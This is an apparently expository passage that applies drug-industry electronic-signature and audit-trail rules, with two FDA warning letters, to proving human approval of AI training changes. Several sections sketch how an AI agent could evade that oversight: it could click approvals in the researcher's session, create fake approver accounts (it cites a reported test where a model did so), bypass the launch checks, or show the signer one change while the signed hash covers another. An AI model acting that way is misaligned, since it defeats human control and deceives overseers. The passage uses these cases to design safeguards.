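The touch also does not prove what the person meant to allow. Most keys have no screen, so the researcher depends on the computer to show what the touch is for. An agent that controlled the browser could open an approval request just when the researcher expected to touch the key to log in to something else. And if the company requires a touch only at the morning login, the session is as open to the agent for the rest of the day as it would be after a password login.

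### The agent in the approver's session

In the training-change example, suppose the researcher logs in at 08:55 and starts the agent in the same session. The agent submits its change, and at 09:40 the approval system receives a click on "approve" and stores the researcher's name.

The researcher may have clicked the approval button. The agent may have clicked it while the researcher was in a meeting, under instructions to have the run going by ten. Or the agent may have clicked it because the researcher had told it to approve anything routine. The stored line is identical in all three cases, but only the first would satisfy a rule that required a human to approve the change.

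The inspector could look for outside evidence, as the FDA's inspectors did with the cleanroom times. Building records might show that the researcher was on another floor at 09:40. If the company logs the agent's actions somewhere the agent has no write access, that log might include the click. But if the researcher was at the desk and there is no such log, the inspector can't tell who signed.

A one-click approval would fail both sets of drug rules before anyone asked about agents. Part 11 requires at least the password for each later signature in a session, and the draft Annex 11 forbids signers to rely on an earlier login. Asking for more proof at 09:40 changes what an impostor would need:

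| The approval system asks for | An agent in the session would need | A colleague at the unlocked computer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| The password again | The password, perhaps captured earlier | The password |
| A touch on a hardware key | A touch that the researcher meant for something else | The key |
| A fingerprint on the key | A fingerprint that the researcher meant for something else | The researcher's help |

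In the first row, the agent needs no human accomplice. Part 11's rule on collusion is meant to stop one person from misusing a signature alone, because a second person may refuse to help or may tell others. A second agent would be a poor substitute for that person, especially if both agents were copies of the same model and likely to make the same choice.

Separating the agent from the researcher's session would help more than anything in the table. The agent would work under its own account, without the right to approve, and the researcher would approve on a device where no agent runs. Part 11 already requires companies to check, where appropriate, that an instruction comes from a valid device, so the approval system could refuse requests from any other device. The separation would also protect the company from staff who deny their approvals. Part 11 was meant to make a signature hard to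 deny, but as long as agents share the sessions, a researcher whose approval turned out badly can plausibly blame the agent.

The arrangement would still depend on who administers the accounts. An agent that maintains the company's internal software might have administrator rights over the approval system. It could then give its own account the right to approve, or create a fictitious approver and register a key under that name. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI model created fake accounts.

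Managers who reviewed only their own employees' accounts would miss an invented approver, who has no manager. A reviewer would need to match every account to a real person, using staff records that the agents cannot edit. A regulator could also keep its own register of approvers, as European authorities do for Qualified Persons. An inspector could then check the name on an approval against a list that neither the company nor its agents had written.

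## Proving when the approval was given

An inspector could use a register of approvers to check the name on an approval, but not the time beside it. If the researcher in the training-change example entered the approval at 10:30 but typed 09:40 as the time, the name would be genuine and the company would still have broken the limit.

### Recording work as it happens

American drug makers must record their work while they do it. Section 211.100 of the GMP rules, *Written procedures; deviations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), requires production steps to be "documented at the time of performance". Section 211.160(a) of the current Code uses the same words for laboratory controls. Neither section sets a limit in minutes. This recording duty is the source of "contemporaneous" in ALCOA.

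The FDA expects companies to save electronic data at each step. Its example is chromatography, a test that separates a sample into its components. The instrument runs a set of injections, and the FDA wants the company to save the data after each one instead of at the end of the set. Otherwise an analyst could discard a bad result before the system stored it.

A system that saves entries automatically stamps each one with the time somebody typed it, which may be hours after the event. The FDA therefore suggests combining automatic saving with a written procedure that tells staff to enter data immediately. Staff also may not write results on loose paper that they will throw away after copying the results into the official notebook.

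In its data-integrity guidance, PIC/S (2021) extends the duty to decisions. The record should show the decision, the reasons for it and what influenced it at the time. This suits approvals well, because a researcher who writes down the reasons a week later already knows how the run turned out and would find it hard to keep that knowledge out of the account.

### Late entries

Suppose a technician weighs an ingredient at 09:00, forgets to record it, and at 16:00 writes down the correct weight from memory with the time 09:00. The weight is accurate, but the entry still breaks the rule, because the technician had to record the weight at the time of weighing. A technician who never weighed anything could write the same entry. An inspector can't tell the two apart from the page, so the rule has to treat both as failures.

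A proper late entry shows when it was actually written. The technician would date it 16:00, state that the weighing took place at about 09:00, explain the delay, sign the entry and attach the balance's printed slip if there was one. Under PIC/S's similar rules for corrections, whoever changes an entry initials and dates the change and, where appropriate, gives a reason. Section 211.160(a) also requires laboratories to record and justify any departure from their written controls. The violation remains, but the record discloses it and doesn't mislead anyone.

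PIC/S accepts a late signature in exceptional cases where someone else records the work. For example, an operator in a sterile area may be unable to write without putting the product at risk. A second person then records the work as it happens and names both of them in the record, and the operator countersigns afterwards. A researcher working at a screen has no comparable reason to sign late.

### Clocks and the order of steps

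A timestamp is weak proof of when an approval was given if the signer can change the clock. Part 11 requires audit trails to record the date and time independently, but it does not mention clock settings or time zones. In later guidance, PIC/S expects companies to synchronise the clocks of connected systems and keep ordinary users from changing them. Under the draft Annex 11 that PIC/S put out for comment, any change to the system time would create an entry in the audit trail.

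The World Health Organization (WHO) also considered work done away from a computer. WHO (2016) asked for synchronised clocks across a facility and, where possible, automatic recording of the time of manual jobs such as weighing. Its replacement, *Guideline on data integrity* (WHO, 2021), calls for companies to keep an official time source close to the work. This matters because a technician who has to walk to another room to see a clock will probably guess the time instead.

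Time zone differences can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the researcher in the example works in California in winter, and the training computers keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead. An approval at 09:40 in California is 17:40 UTC. If the computers logged the start of the run at 10:00 UTC, the run began seven hours and 40 minutes before the approval, but the logged times make it look as if the approval came first. The draft Annex 11 would require the time zone, where applicable, in both the audit trail and the signature. Even within one time zone, if the two clocks disagreed by 25 minutes, records showing an approval 20 minutes before the run could hide a run that started before it was approved.

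Companies can avoid some of this by making the system enforce the order of steps. Section 11.10(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires, where appropriate, "operational system checks to enforce permitted sequencing of steps and events". In a drug factory, the software might block the mixing step until a second person has verified the weighing. In the example, the program that launches training runs would start a run only if it found the researcher's approval.

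A check like this is the kind of lock the Beijing limit would need, and it works even when the clocks are wrong. But an inspector who arrives six months later has to confirm that the check was on that morning and that nobody, including the agent, could have started the run another way.

### The Tentamus letter

The FDA's warning letter *Tentamus India Private Limited* (3 March 2026) describes both backdating and pre-signing at one laboratory in Hyderabad that tests medicines for other companies. Those companies use its results to judge the quality of their drugs. The FDA inspected the laboratory from 14 to 22 August 2025.

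On the first day, the laboratory manager was still signing reconciliation records for spectrometry analyses in front of a witness, and backdating them by more than five months to 6 March 2025. The FDA also found five blank preventive maintenance forms on which somebody had already signed the "Performed by" section and entered the date 9 January 2025. Anyone could have filled in the details later, and the forms would have looked like complete records from January.

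As the inspection began, the investigator saw staff trying to remove two large garbage bags of torn analytical records, including chromatography results and annotated spreadsheets from a study validating a test for impurities. The study's official records contained only handwritten values, and the original data was in the bags. Under the laboratory's own procedures, errors were not a valid reason to destroy printouts.

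Staff also kept personal diaries of procedures, results, changes to methods and deviations, and the company had no procedure for controlling or retaining them. Some of these notes may have been the only records staff made at the time. If so, the official records were later copies, and an inspector would need the diaries to find out when the work took place.

The laboratory limited the investigator's access to records in other ways. It did not hand over documents that staff had removed from the quality control laboratory. It denied using certain internal audit forms, then claimed that it had last used them 12 months before the inspection. The investigator found eight of the forms in the office of the microbiology manager, who said senior management had told him not to share details of audits. One audit, dated 7 July 2025, about six weeks before the inspection, had found that sample plates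 were missing from an incubator, although the logbook showed them as placed there. The FDA treated the limits on access as a separate ground for declaring the drugs adulterated.

The FDA also objected to a changed result. In September 2023, the laboratory reported that a sample contained too many microbes to count. It later issued two revised reports for the same sample and test date with a passing result, but had no investigation or other document to justify the change.

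The company replied in September 2025 that it had suspended the supervisor seen backdating, and it promised more training and an outside review of how far the backdating went. The FDA found this inadequate because the company had not committed to finding out how far documentation failures extended across the firm, or how they affected the data it gave to drug makers. The company also had not identified a root cause or put adequate controls in place. FDA inspectors had cited the laboratory for late recording in multiple inspections, so one supervisor's conduct is an unlikely explanation.

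The company's other answers mostly tried to narrow the problem:

- It argued that the torn validation records did not concern drugs for the United States. The FDA answered that the laboratory used the same procedures, equipment and practices for every product, and had proposed nothing immediate to stop the destruction or the use of diaries.
- It made the same argument about the changed microbe count, and later added that the customer had told it not to investigate because the test was "for informational purposes only". The FDA answered that an agreement with a customer cannot override GMP duties.
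- It wrote a procedure for its informal audits. The FDA objected that staff could still find and fix problems outside the system that the quality unit tracks.

An AI company could similarly argue that a backdated approval concerned only a research run and not a model it meant to release. The FDA's reasoning would still apply. If the same people and software record approvals for both kinds of run, a false date on one approval is a reason to doubt the others.

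### Two offences, opposite proofs

The case against the Tentamus manager depended on someone seeing him sign. Without that, the records might have passed as genuine ones from March. Inspectors of software approvals will rarely see anybody sign, so they need evidence that lets them establish afterwards when an approval was given.

To rule out backdating, a company has to show that the signed record existed by its stated time. Someone outside the company could have received a copy and issued a receipt at that time, since a forger who signs in August cannot obtain a receipt from March. To rule out pre-signing, the company has to show that the signer made the record no earlier than the work or document it refers to. If the signature covers a hash of the document (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), the signer cannot have produced the signature before the document existed.

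Each kind of evidence works against only one of the two offences. An outside receipt from 9 January for one of the blank maintenance forms would only have confirmed that the signature was already there. A manager who signs in August can easily include the hash of a document from March.

Proving that someone cheated takes the reverse of the evidence that clears an honest signer:

| | Backdating | Pre-signing |
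|---|---|---|
| An honest company shows that | The signed record existed by the stated time | The signature came after the work or document |
| It could use | An outside timestamp | A hash of the finished document inside the signed record |
| An inspector proves the offence by showing that | The signature was made later than its date | The signature existed before the work or document |
| At Tentamus | A witness saw the manager sign in August | The forms carried signatures but no details of any work |

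Paper systems can also show the earliest time a form could have been signed. The FDA suggests that companies issue blank forms in numbered sets and account for every one, and PIC/S wants a register of when each form was issued. If the quality unit hands out form 212 on the morning of the maintenance, nobody can have signed it the week before. The Tentamus forms would have been harder to misuse under such a system, because someone would have had to explain why five of them were still blank seven months later.

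### Dates in software records

AI companies usually keep code and configuration files in git, a version-control system that stores every saved version of a file. Each saved version, called a commit, records when the author wrote the change and when somebody committed it. By default, git takes both dates from the clock of the computer the person or agent is using, but the user can backdate a commit with one short command.

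A digital signature on the commit doesn't solve this, because the signer can sign a false date in the first place.

Git is better evidence of order. Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so a commit that records an approval must be later than the commit with the proposed change, which helps against pre-signing. But somebody with enough access can rebuild the whole sequence with new dates, and an inspector would notice only if someone had kept the old hashes. A server's log of when it received each commit is also useful, provided the company and its agents do not control the server.

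A trusted timestamp gives outside evidence that an approval was signed no later than a given time. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the company sends a hash of the signed approval to a timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result, called a token. The service receives only the hash, so the company does not have to reveal anything about its training methods. An inspector can later compute the hash again and check it against the token.

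The token shows that the record existed by that time, as long as the service's clock was right and nobody had stolen its signing key. It does not identify who approved the change. The company must send the hash of the signed approval, because a token for the unsigned proposal would not show that the researcher had agreed to it by then.

A dishonest timestamping service could issue a token with a false time. Public append-only logs make this harder because the operator can add entries but cannot remove or reorder them without contradicting copies that other people already hold. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose improperly issued website certificates. An AI company could publish only the hashes of its approvals in a log of this kind, and to backdate an entry, the operator would have to change a history that outsiders had already copied. This works only if outsiders keep copies and compare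 them.

To show that an approval was not signed before a certain time, it should include something that nobody could have known before then. The hash of the proposed configuration file will do if there is good evidence of when the agent finished the file. Otherwise the agent might have finished it days earlier and held it back. An unpredictable number from an outside source is stronger evidence, and the US standards agency NIST has run a public service that issues a new random number every minute. If the signed approval has the number from 09:39 and an outside token from 09:41, somebody or something signed it within those two minutes.

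Even that does not establish when the researcher decided. Suppose that on Monday the researcher sets the approval system to sign whatever the agent submits that week. Every signature would come after its document and have a prompt outside timestamp, although the researcher had approved all the documents in advance. This would be the software equivalent of the blank forms at Tentamus. Requiring the researcher to take a new action for each approval, on a device where no agent runs, would prevent it.

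### An outside timestamp at 14:05

In the training-change example, suppose the approval is marked 09:40 and the run's log shows a start at 10:00. The company also has a valid token from an outside timestamping service, stamped 14:05.

The token proves that the approval existed in its present form by 14:05. It doesn't prove that the approval existed at 09:40, or at any time before the run started. It also doesn't prove backdating, because several histories would leave the same three times:

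- The researcher approved the change at 09:40, and the company sends its approvals for timestamping in one batch each afternoon.
- The researcher noticed at 13:50 that the approval was missing and entered it with the time 09:40.
- The agent started the run without approval and wrote the record itself after lunch.

The company's other approvals might help the inspector choose between them. If every approval that day has a token from 14:05, a daily batch is the likely explanation. If the others all have tokens issued within a minute of approval, this one needs explaining, and the timestamping service may be able to confirm or rule out a breakdown that morning. Without such evidence, the inspector can only conclude that the company has not shown that approval came first. The company would then fail under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing signatories proposed.

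If the researcher approved the change aloud at 09:40 but recorded the approval only at 14:05, the record should carry the time 14:05 and explain the delay. A recording of the call might then persuade an inspector that approval came first. Entering 09:40 instead would make the record look falsified, even if the researcher did approve the change then.

The company could avoid the problem by having its launch program require the outside token before starting a run. A token from 09:41 would then show that the approval existed 19 minutes before the logged start of 10:00, but that start time also comes from the company's own computers. If the run began at 09:30 and someone altered the log, the approval was still late.

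To close that gap, the company needs evidence that the run began no earlier than the approval. If it rents its computers, the cloud provider's usage records might show when the computers started running. The company could also use the token to set the random seed, the number that determines choices such as the order of the training data. A run with that seed could not have begun before the token existed. But checking the seed would require repeating the first steps of training, and large runs do not always repeat exactly.

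## Tying the signature to the exact thing approved

Even with good evidence of who approved the training change and when, an inspector would need to know whether the run used the configuration the researcher had seen. In Part 11, section 11.50 covers what a reader must be able to see about a signature, and section 11.70 covers the link between a signature and its record.

### What a signed record must show

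Under section 11.50 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. All three items must appear whenever a person reads the record, on a screen or on paper.

When the FDA issued the rule in 1997, it refused to accept a user name in place of the printed name because it wanted anyone to be able to read who had signed and wanted signers to feel the importance of signing. It also required the record to state what the signature meant, because a signature on paper usually has words such as "reviewed by" next to it, while a password leaves no such context. The section applies to every signed electronic record, even if no regulation requires the signature.

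One commenter objected that section 11.50 would not prevent inaccurate entries. The FDA replied that the section was meant only to document who signed, when, and in what role. "Approved" is therefore a complete statement of a signature's meaning under the rule, even if nobody can tell exactly what the signer approved.

### The link and "ordinary means"

Section 11.70 requires companies to link each signature to its record so that nobody can cut it out, copy it or otherwise transfer it to falsify a record "by ordinary means". The FDA's stricter first proposal would have required signatures to be "verifiably bound" to their records. Many commenters called that unattainable, or excessive compared with the rules for paper. Some argued that written procedures would be enough, and two said that the people able to separate a signature from its record were unlikely to falsify anything.

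The FDA rejected both arguments. Electronic signatures are easy to copy, so it wanted a technical link and would not rely on people's good character. But it softened "bound" to "linked" to give companies more choice of method. It added "by ordinary means" after commenters pointed out that a determined person could defeat any control.

Part 11 doesn't define "ordinary means." On a natural reading, a company complies if its staff can't move a signature with the program's normal functions, even if a database administrator could do it with one command. That may be tolerable in a drug factory, where few people have the access and the skill. At an AI company, many engineers and the agents they run routinely edit databases with scripts. A law that borrowed the phrase would need to define it by what the most capable person or agent with access could do.

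Section 11.70 also covers only the transfer of a signature, not edits to a record that has already been signed. Part 11 addresses those edits through its validation and audit-trail requirements, which the FDA largely stopped enforcing in 2003. An AI law that copied only section 11.70 would not cover them.

The European Commission's draft Annex 11 would close this gap. A system would have to prevent changes to a signed record or make a changed record "clearly appear as unsigned". Where applicable, the system would also ask signers what their signature means and display their role. If someone signs on paper for an electronic record, the draft suggests printing the record's hash on the signature page, but it doesn't suggest a hash for fully electronic signatures.

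The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, already expects something similar. Its *GXP Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) asks companies to consider how their systems record a signature so that nobody can alter it without invalidating it. It rejects a pasted picture of a signature or a typed footnote stating that someone signed. *Examples of issues with remote approval* (2020), UK guidance for people working from home, explains that a company can't easily control who pastes such a picture, and warns against relying on an email alone for more critical approvals.

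### A name in a database

Software often stores a signature as a database entry. AVEVA's *Signature/Record Linking* (2025), a manual page for batch-management software, quotes section 11.70 and lists the database tables that hold user information for "Done by" and "Check by" signatures.

Suppose the AI company's system stores approvals in one table and proposed configurations in another. The approval for change 4471 is a row with the change number, the researcher's name, the time 09:40 and the word "approved". Anyone who can write to the configuration table can alter the configuration for change 4471, and the approval will look as valid as before. The researcher's name can also be copied to change 4472 by anyone who can write to the approval table. The company can restrict access and log every edit, but the inspector then has to trust the restrictions, the log and whoever administers them.

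Files stored outside the database are another weakness. *The Attachment Problem*, an article by the laboratory-software company LabLynx, describes signed laboratory records that point to an instrument file on a shared drive. The signature doesn't cover the file, so anyone with access to the folder can replace it. Approvals of training changes would nearly always have this problem, because training data is too large to keep inside an approval record.

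### How a digital signature works

A digital signature makes the link depend on the content. The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone can use the related public key to check signatures. The example below uses RSA, one of two digital signature standards that the FDA knew of in 1997, but its numbers are far too small for real use. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.

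Suppose the document is just the number 2600, which is how many training examples the agent wants to replace. The toy hash multiplies each digit by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The researcher's device hashes the document. For 2600 it gets (2 × 1) + (6 × 2) + 0 + 0 = 14.
2. The device signs the hash with the private key. It raises 14 to the power of 7, which is 105,413,504, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The signature is 20.
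3. The inspector verifies the signature with the public key. The cube of 20 is 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 14 after division by 33. The inspector also hashes the document and gets 14. The two numbers match, so the signature is valid.
4. Someone changes one character, so that the document reads 3600. Its hash is now (3 × 1) + (6 × 2) = 15. The signature still gives 14, and verification fails.

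Verification would also fail if somebody copied the signature to a record with a different hash. The FDA noted this advantage in 1997 but let companies link signatures to records in other ways, such as software locks that stop people from copying the signature codes.

The toy version is easy to break. Anyone can work out the private key from 33 and 3, and the document 8300 also has the hash 14. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits. A hash function such as SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that finding a second document with the same hash should be impractical. SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. These methods weaken with age, so a company that keeps approvals for many years may have to protect old records with a newer method before anyone can break the old one.

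### A specimen approval record

In the training-change example, the researcher could sign a record like the one below. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Field | Specimen entry | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Replace 2,600 training examples with examples the agent wrote; previous signed version 5b07… | Gives a signed version to measure the change against |
| Code version | Hash of the complete software package, 9f2c… | Covers outside libraries as well as the company's own code |
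| Configuration | Hash of the configuration file, 41ae… | Exposes an edit to any setting |
| Data | Hash of a list that contains the hash of every data file, c803… | Exposes a swapped file without storing the data in the record |
| Evaluation report | Hash of the report on a small trial run, 77d1… | Identifies the test results submitted with the request |
| Predicted effect | Coding score rises by 1 to 3 points; safety scores do not fall | Allows a comparison with what happened |
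| Conditions | One run, at most 500 chip-hours; pause if a safety score falls | Sets the limits of the permission |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day | Stops anyone from using the approval next month |
| Meaning of signature | "I have read the evaluation report and approve one run with the listed files" | Separates approval from authorship or a partial review |
| Signatures | Reviewer from outside the team, 09:36; researcher, 09:40 | Each signature covers the hash of all the fields above |

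Suppose the agent raises the number of replaced examples to 3,600 at 09:52. If the researcher had approved only "the new training run", the approval would apply equally to the original run and the altered one. The company could argue that the researcher had meant to allow small adjustments.

With the specimen record, the launch program would hash the files it was about to use, find that the configuration and data no longer matched, and refuse to start. If the agent got around the launch program, an inspector could still find the mismatch by hashing the files that ran, provided the company had kept them. But a dishonest company could archive the approved files and run different ones.

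The method also works only if the files exist when the researcher signs. If the agent writes new examples during the run, nobody can hash them at 09:40. The researcher could instead approve the exact model and instructions that will produce the examples, with a limit on their number, and the company could hash the examples as they arrive. This approval is weaker because the researcher hasn't seen the examples.

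Conditional approvals also need follow-up. The European Commission's draft lets a company conditionally approve a computer system that has not yet met every acceptance criterion. The company must first document why the shortcomings will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity, state the condition in its report, and follow up closely. In the specimen, a person or program outside the agent's control would have to watch the safety scores and be able to pause the run.

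### When one approval can cover a batch

Laboratory software can let people sign many records at once, and Agilent's *eSignature* advertises "selective or batch signing". One approval for several training changes is reasonable if a single judgement settles every item and nothing can be added to the list after signing. If the agent wants to repeat a run 12 times with different random seeds, the researcher could sign one list of 12 configuration hashes, and a thirteenth run would need a new approval. Twelve different reward signals would need 12 decisions, because a good reason for accepting one may not apply to another.

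A batch approval can also hide when the work took place. MHRA advises against combining several operations into one computer transaction, because the audit trail doesn't capture the user's name and the time until the user saves the transaction. If the researcher reviewed 12 changes during the day and saved them all at 17:00, the record would contain one time for 12 decisions. The system should save each approval or refusal as the researcher makes it.

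Reviewing decisions one at a time can miss patterns that appear across many of them. Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that rated the seriousness of production problems at a European drug company. Quality staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Reviewers noticed that one packaging site never received a high rating only when they compared several months of ratings. The model had been trained on data from a factory making sterile products and relied on words that the packaging site didn't use. An AI company would likewise need someone to review approved changes together. The draft Annex 11 similarly requires periodic reviews of computer systems to assess the combined effect of changes and search for unapproved ones.

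### Mandato, a design for signed permissions

Digital signatures can also limit an AI agent's actions. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every request against a signed mandate.

A mandate identifies the person or organisation giving the permission, the agent (including its model version), the tools it may use, the period of validity and any other conditions. It can also restrict the values the agent may send to a tool and how often the agent may use that tool. Each permission belongs to one of three classes. The program carries out "auto" requests immediately, holds "confirm" requests until a human agrees, and blocks "forbid" requests and anything that no mandate covers. It makes these decisions using fixed rules, without a language model. An agent may pass its permissions to another agent only if the mandate allows it, and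 can't change "confirm" to "auto" when it does so.

The researcher's approval could become a mandate to start one run before 18:00 with configuration 41ae…. The launch program would still have to hash the files itself, since an agent could send the approved hash with a different file. The protection also covers only tools that refuse every connection except Mandato's, so an agent with another route to the training computers could bypass it.

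For "confirm" requests, Mandato's console shows the human the requested action beside the clause that requires confirmation. Mandato then adds its decision to a log where each entry includes the previous entry's hash. The published log format has no field for the signature of the person who confirmed, so an inspector might find a confirmation without a signed authorisation of that action. A person can also ratify a blocked or held action afterwards by adding a signed entry, which leaves the earlier entries unchanged, but this could not satisfy a rule that requires approval first.

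Racioppi describes Mandato, a system still under construction, and reports no measurements. The published work is a design, a specification with more than 170 requirements, and a test plan. One target is to keep the added delay for 95% of automatic requests to at most 5% of a tool's median running time. Another is to log every request, even when parts of the system crash. The plan would also measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they abandon them. Until someone runs these tests, Mandato is evidence only that the parts can be combined in a design.

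### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid digital signature proves that someone or something used the researcher's private key to sign a particular hash. It doesn't prove that the researcher did the signing, or when it happened, or that the signed content is true. If the agent invented the test results in the evaluation report, the false report would still match the signed hash.

The signing screen is a harder problem because people can't read a hash and must rely on software to show them what it stands for. If the agent helped build the approval page, the page could show the researcher a change of 2,600 examples while sending the signing device the hash of a file with 3,600. The signature would verify, the launch program would accept the file, and every hash in the record would match. The inspector would see a valid approval for the 3,600-example file, even though the researcher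 was never shown that change.

The MHRA Inspectorate's *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015) warns that reviewers who see only printed or fixed reports are unlikely to detect anomalies, even when the reports come from a validated system. Whoever prepares a report can influence which data it includes and how it presents them, so the inspectors want reviewers to look at the original raw data. An agent's summary of its own change deserves at least as much suspicion, but a researcher can't read thousands of training examples before every approval.

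The company could reduce the risk by having the researcher sign on a separate device whose software no agent can edit. The device would fetch the files, compute their hashes and display the differences from the last signed version. It could also save a copy of what it displayed and include that copy's hash in the signed record. An inspector could then compare that copy with the files, although the copy would still come from a device that the company controls.

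## Finding records that were deleted or never made

Verifying the signature, time and contents of every approval on file doesn't show whether the file is complete. Someone may have deleted a refusal, or the agent may have started a run that nobody submitted for approval. Drug regulators require an audit trail mainly to guard against deletions and hidden changes. To find work that was never entered in the official file, their inspectors compare the file with other records of the work.

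### What an audit trail captures

Paragraph (e) of the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not "obscure previously recorded information". The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA copy the trail.

Suppose the limit for an impurity is 0.5%, and an analyst changes a result from 0.6% to 0.4%. If the software overwrites the old figure, a reviewer sees only a passing result. Alstrup (2024), a Danish medicines inspector, compared electronic records without a validated audit trail to notes written with a pencil that has a rubber on the end. If the software keeps both figures, the reviewer can see that the batch first failed and ask why. The analyst may have a good reason, such as a mistyped sample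 weight. Even when an investigation has properly ruled out a result, the FDA expects the batch record to include both the result and the investigation report.

Paragraph (e) specifies only the date and time of each action. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA wanted the trail for a chromatography run to include the user's name, the settings used to calculate the result and the details of any reprocessing. It also counts system-level events, such as attempts to log in or delete a file, as part of the trail. The European Commission's draft Annex 11 would require the trail to include the old and new values and the user's role, and the software to ask for a reason whenever someone changed a value. If the researcher in the training-change example refused the change on Monday and approved it on Tuesday, the trail would show both decisions.

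However, the draft requires this only for "manual user interactions". A change an agent makes through its own service account is arguably not manual, so an AI company could follow the draft's wording and still leave out the entries an inspector would most want to see. A rule for AI approvals would have to cover every change to a record, whether a person or a program made it.

### Who can switch the trail off

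Under the European Commission's draft, the audit trail must stay on, and no user may be able to edit it. Only an administrator who does no GMP work could deactivate it or change its settings, and doing so would create an entry. A reviewer who found a gap could then look up who had caused it.

*What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an opinion piece by Buta on ISPE's blog, describes a common design in which the application only adds rows to the audit trail. Anyone with high-level database access, such as an administrator, can still alter or delete a row directly in the database, and the application will not detect the change.

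Buta recommends a hash chain, in which each row includes the hash of the row before it, as git commits do. A checking program can then locate an edited row. Buta accepts that paragraph (e) does not explicitly require this. Companies can't repair an old trail by adding hashes later, because whoever adds them could alter the rows first.

As with git, an administrator could still rebuild the whole chain unnoticed unless an outsider had kept the old hashes. Deleting the newest rows is even easier, because the shorter chain still verifies. Buta suggests signing the latest hash every day with a key kept offline, or sending it to an outside timestamping service.

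### Who reviews it, and how often

The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to checking the crossings-out on a paper record, so whoever reviews a record should review its audit trail at the same time. The quality unit must do this for all production and control records. If the regulations require a record to be reviewed after each significant step or before release, the company reviews the audit trail then too. If they set no timetable, the company decides how often to review the trail based on risk, and it may review some trails, such as an instrument's communication log, less often.

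The department that generated the data normally reviews the audit trail, according to the ECA Academy's *Responsibilities for the Audit Trail (Review)*. The European Commission's draft would allow a colleague from the same department to review it if they were not directly involved in the work. This reviewer should catch one analyst's misconduct but is less likely to catch a habit that the whole department regards as normal.

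The draft also notes that reading every entry may not be effective. Reviewers should concentrate on changes to critical data and on signs such as repeated work, errors and omissions, preferably using software, and should normally finish before the batch is released. An AI company whose agents produce thousands of entries a day would have little choice but to use software, and would need to keep those agents from writing or changing it.

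### The Ava letter

The FDA's *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026) is a warning letter issued on 14 April 2026 to a company in Willowbrook, Illinois, that makes medicines and active ingredients. Inspectors visited the site between 6 and 21 October 2025. Nearly every control described above had failed there.

Staff shared a username and password for the liquid chromatography equipment that tested medicines for impurities. Analysts also had administrator rights, which let them modify and delete data. Inspectors found several deleted sequences from gas chromatography, a related method, in a computer's recycle bin. A sequence is the list of injections that an instrument runs. Some of the deleted sequences had tested whether the equipment was working properly or whether a product stayed stable over time.

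Ava replied that an employee had broken its procedures by deleting the files without telling a supervisor or quality assurance. It also said that a software update had let users bypass the access restrictions, and that it had since turned off automatic updates. The FDA found the response inadequate because Ava had not explained how managers would make sure the fixes worked, and had not assessed its other paper and computer documentation systems.

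The inspectors also found results that never reached the official records. Ava's analysts often made "trial injections" of real product samples before the official test. In one case, a trial injection of a skin solution met the limit for an impurity, but the analyst injected the sample again and reported the second, more favourable result. In another, a trial result for a different measurement was outside the permitted range. The analyst made a second trial injection, repeated the test from another position in the instrument, and reported a passing result. Ava neither reported nor investigated the failures, and the laboratory notebook did not describe how the analyst prepared the trial samples.

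In 2018 the FDA explained why it objects to laboratories testing real samples "for practice". A laboratory could keep testing until it gets a pass, and then call the failures practice. To check its equipment, it should use a standard solution. If it has to use a real sample, the sample should be well characterised and come from a different batch from the one being tested.

Ava said the operator had failed to record a trial injection, against company procedure and training. That explanation does not fit the gas chromatography tests, because Ava's written procedure required a trial injection and classed it as "only for information purposes". The FDA called it "particularly concerning" that written procedures contained the practice. Ava said it had since removed the instructions. The FDA still wanted an independent review of every trial injection in the previous five years, including any results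 that Ava had used to release a batch.

Another discrepancy involved an infrared spectrometer, an instrument that identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. Its audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025. But Ava's testing records, including the instrument's daily usage log, showed that staff had tested medicines and an active ingredient on it during those days. An analyst told the inspectors that the system often crashed.

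The quality unit was poorly equipped to notice any of this. It had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails or raw data, and since at least 2023, quality control staff had been giving the final approval that Ava's procedure reserved for a separate quality assurance group. Ava thought staff turnover was the likely reason they were giving these approvals.

### Comparing records from different hands

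The inspectors found the problem by comparing the spectrometer's audit trail with its usage log. Neither looked wrong by itself. The audit trail was empty, but it would also have been empty if nobody had used the instrument that week.

A comparison between two sets of records has to run in both directions. At Ava, checking each test in the usage log against the audit trail exposed tests with no trace in the instrument. Checking each injection on the instruments against the official file exposed the unreported trial injections. One activity log had entries from October 2023 to October 2025 for samples in a position that an analyst said was for trial injections. Financial auditors make the same distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the records include every event).

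The mismatch may mean that the spectrometer crashed and lost its audit trail, that somebody switched the trail off, or that staff recorded tests they never did. The FDA did not say which of these happened. It criticised Ava for failing to analyse the effects of past crashes, and the company would have to do that analysis before anyone could rely on that week's results.

The method also fails if someone has altered both records to agree. Ava's analysts controlled much of the evidence and could have destroyed some of it by emptying the recycle bin. Records that people keep for another purpose can help, because a forger may forget about them. For example, the FDA routinely asks for shipping records when it needs to reconstruct what a factory did.

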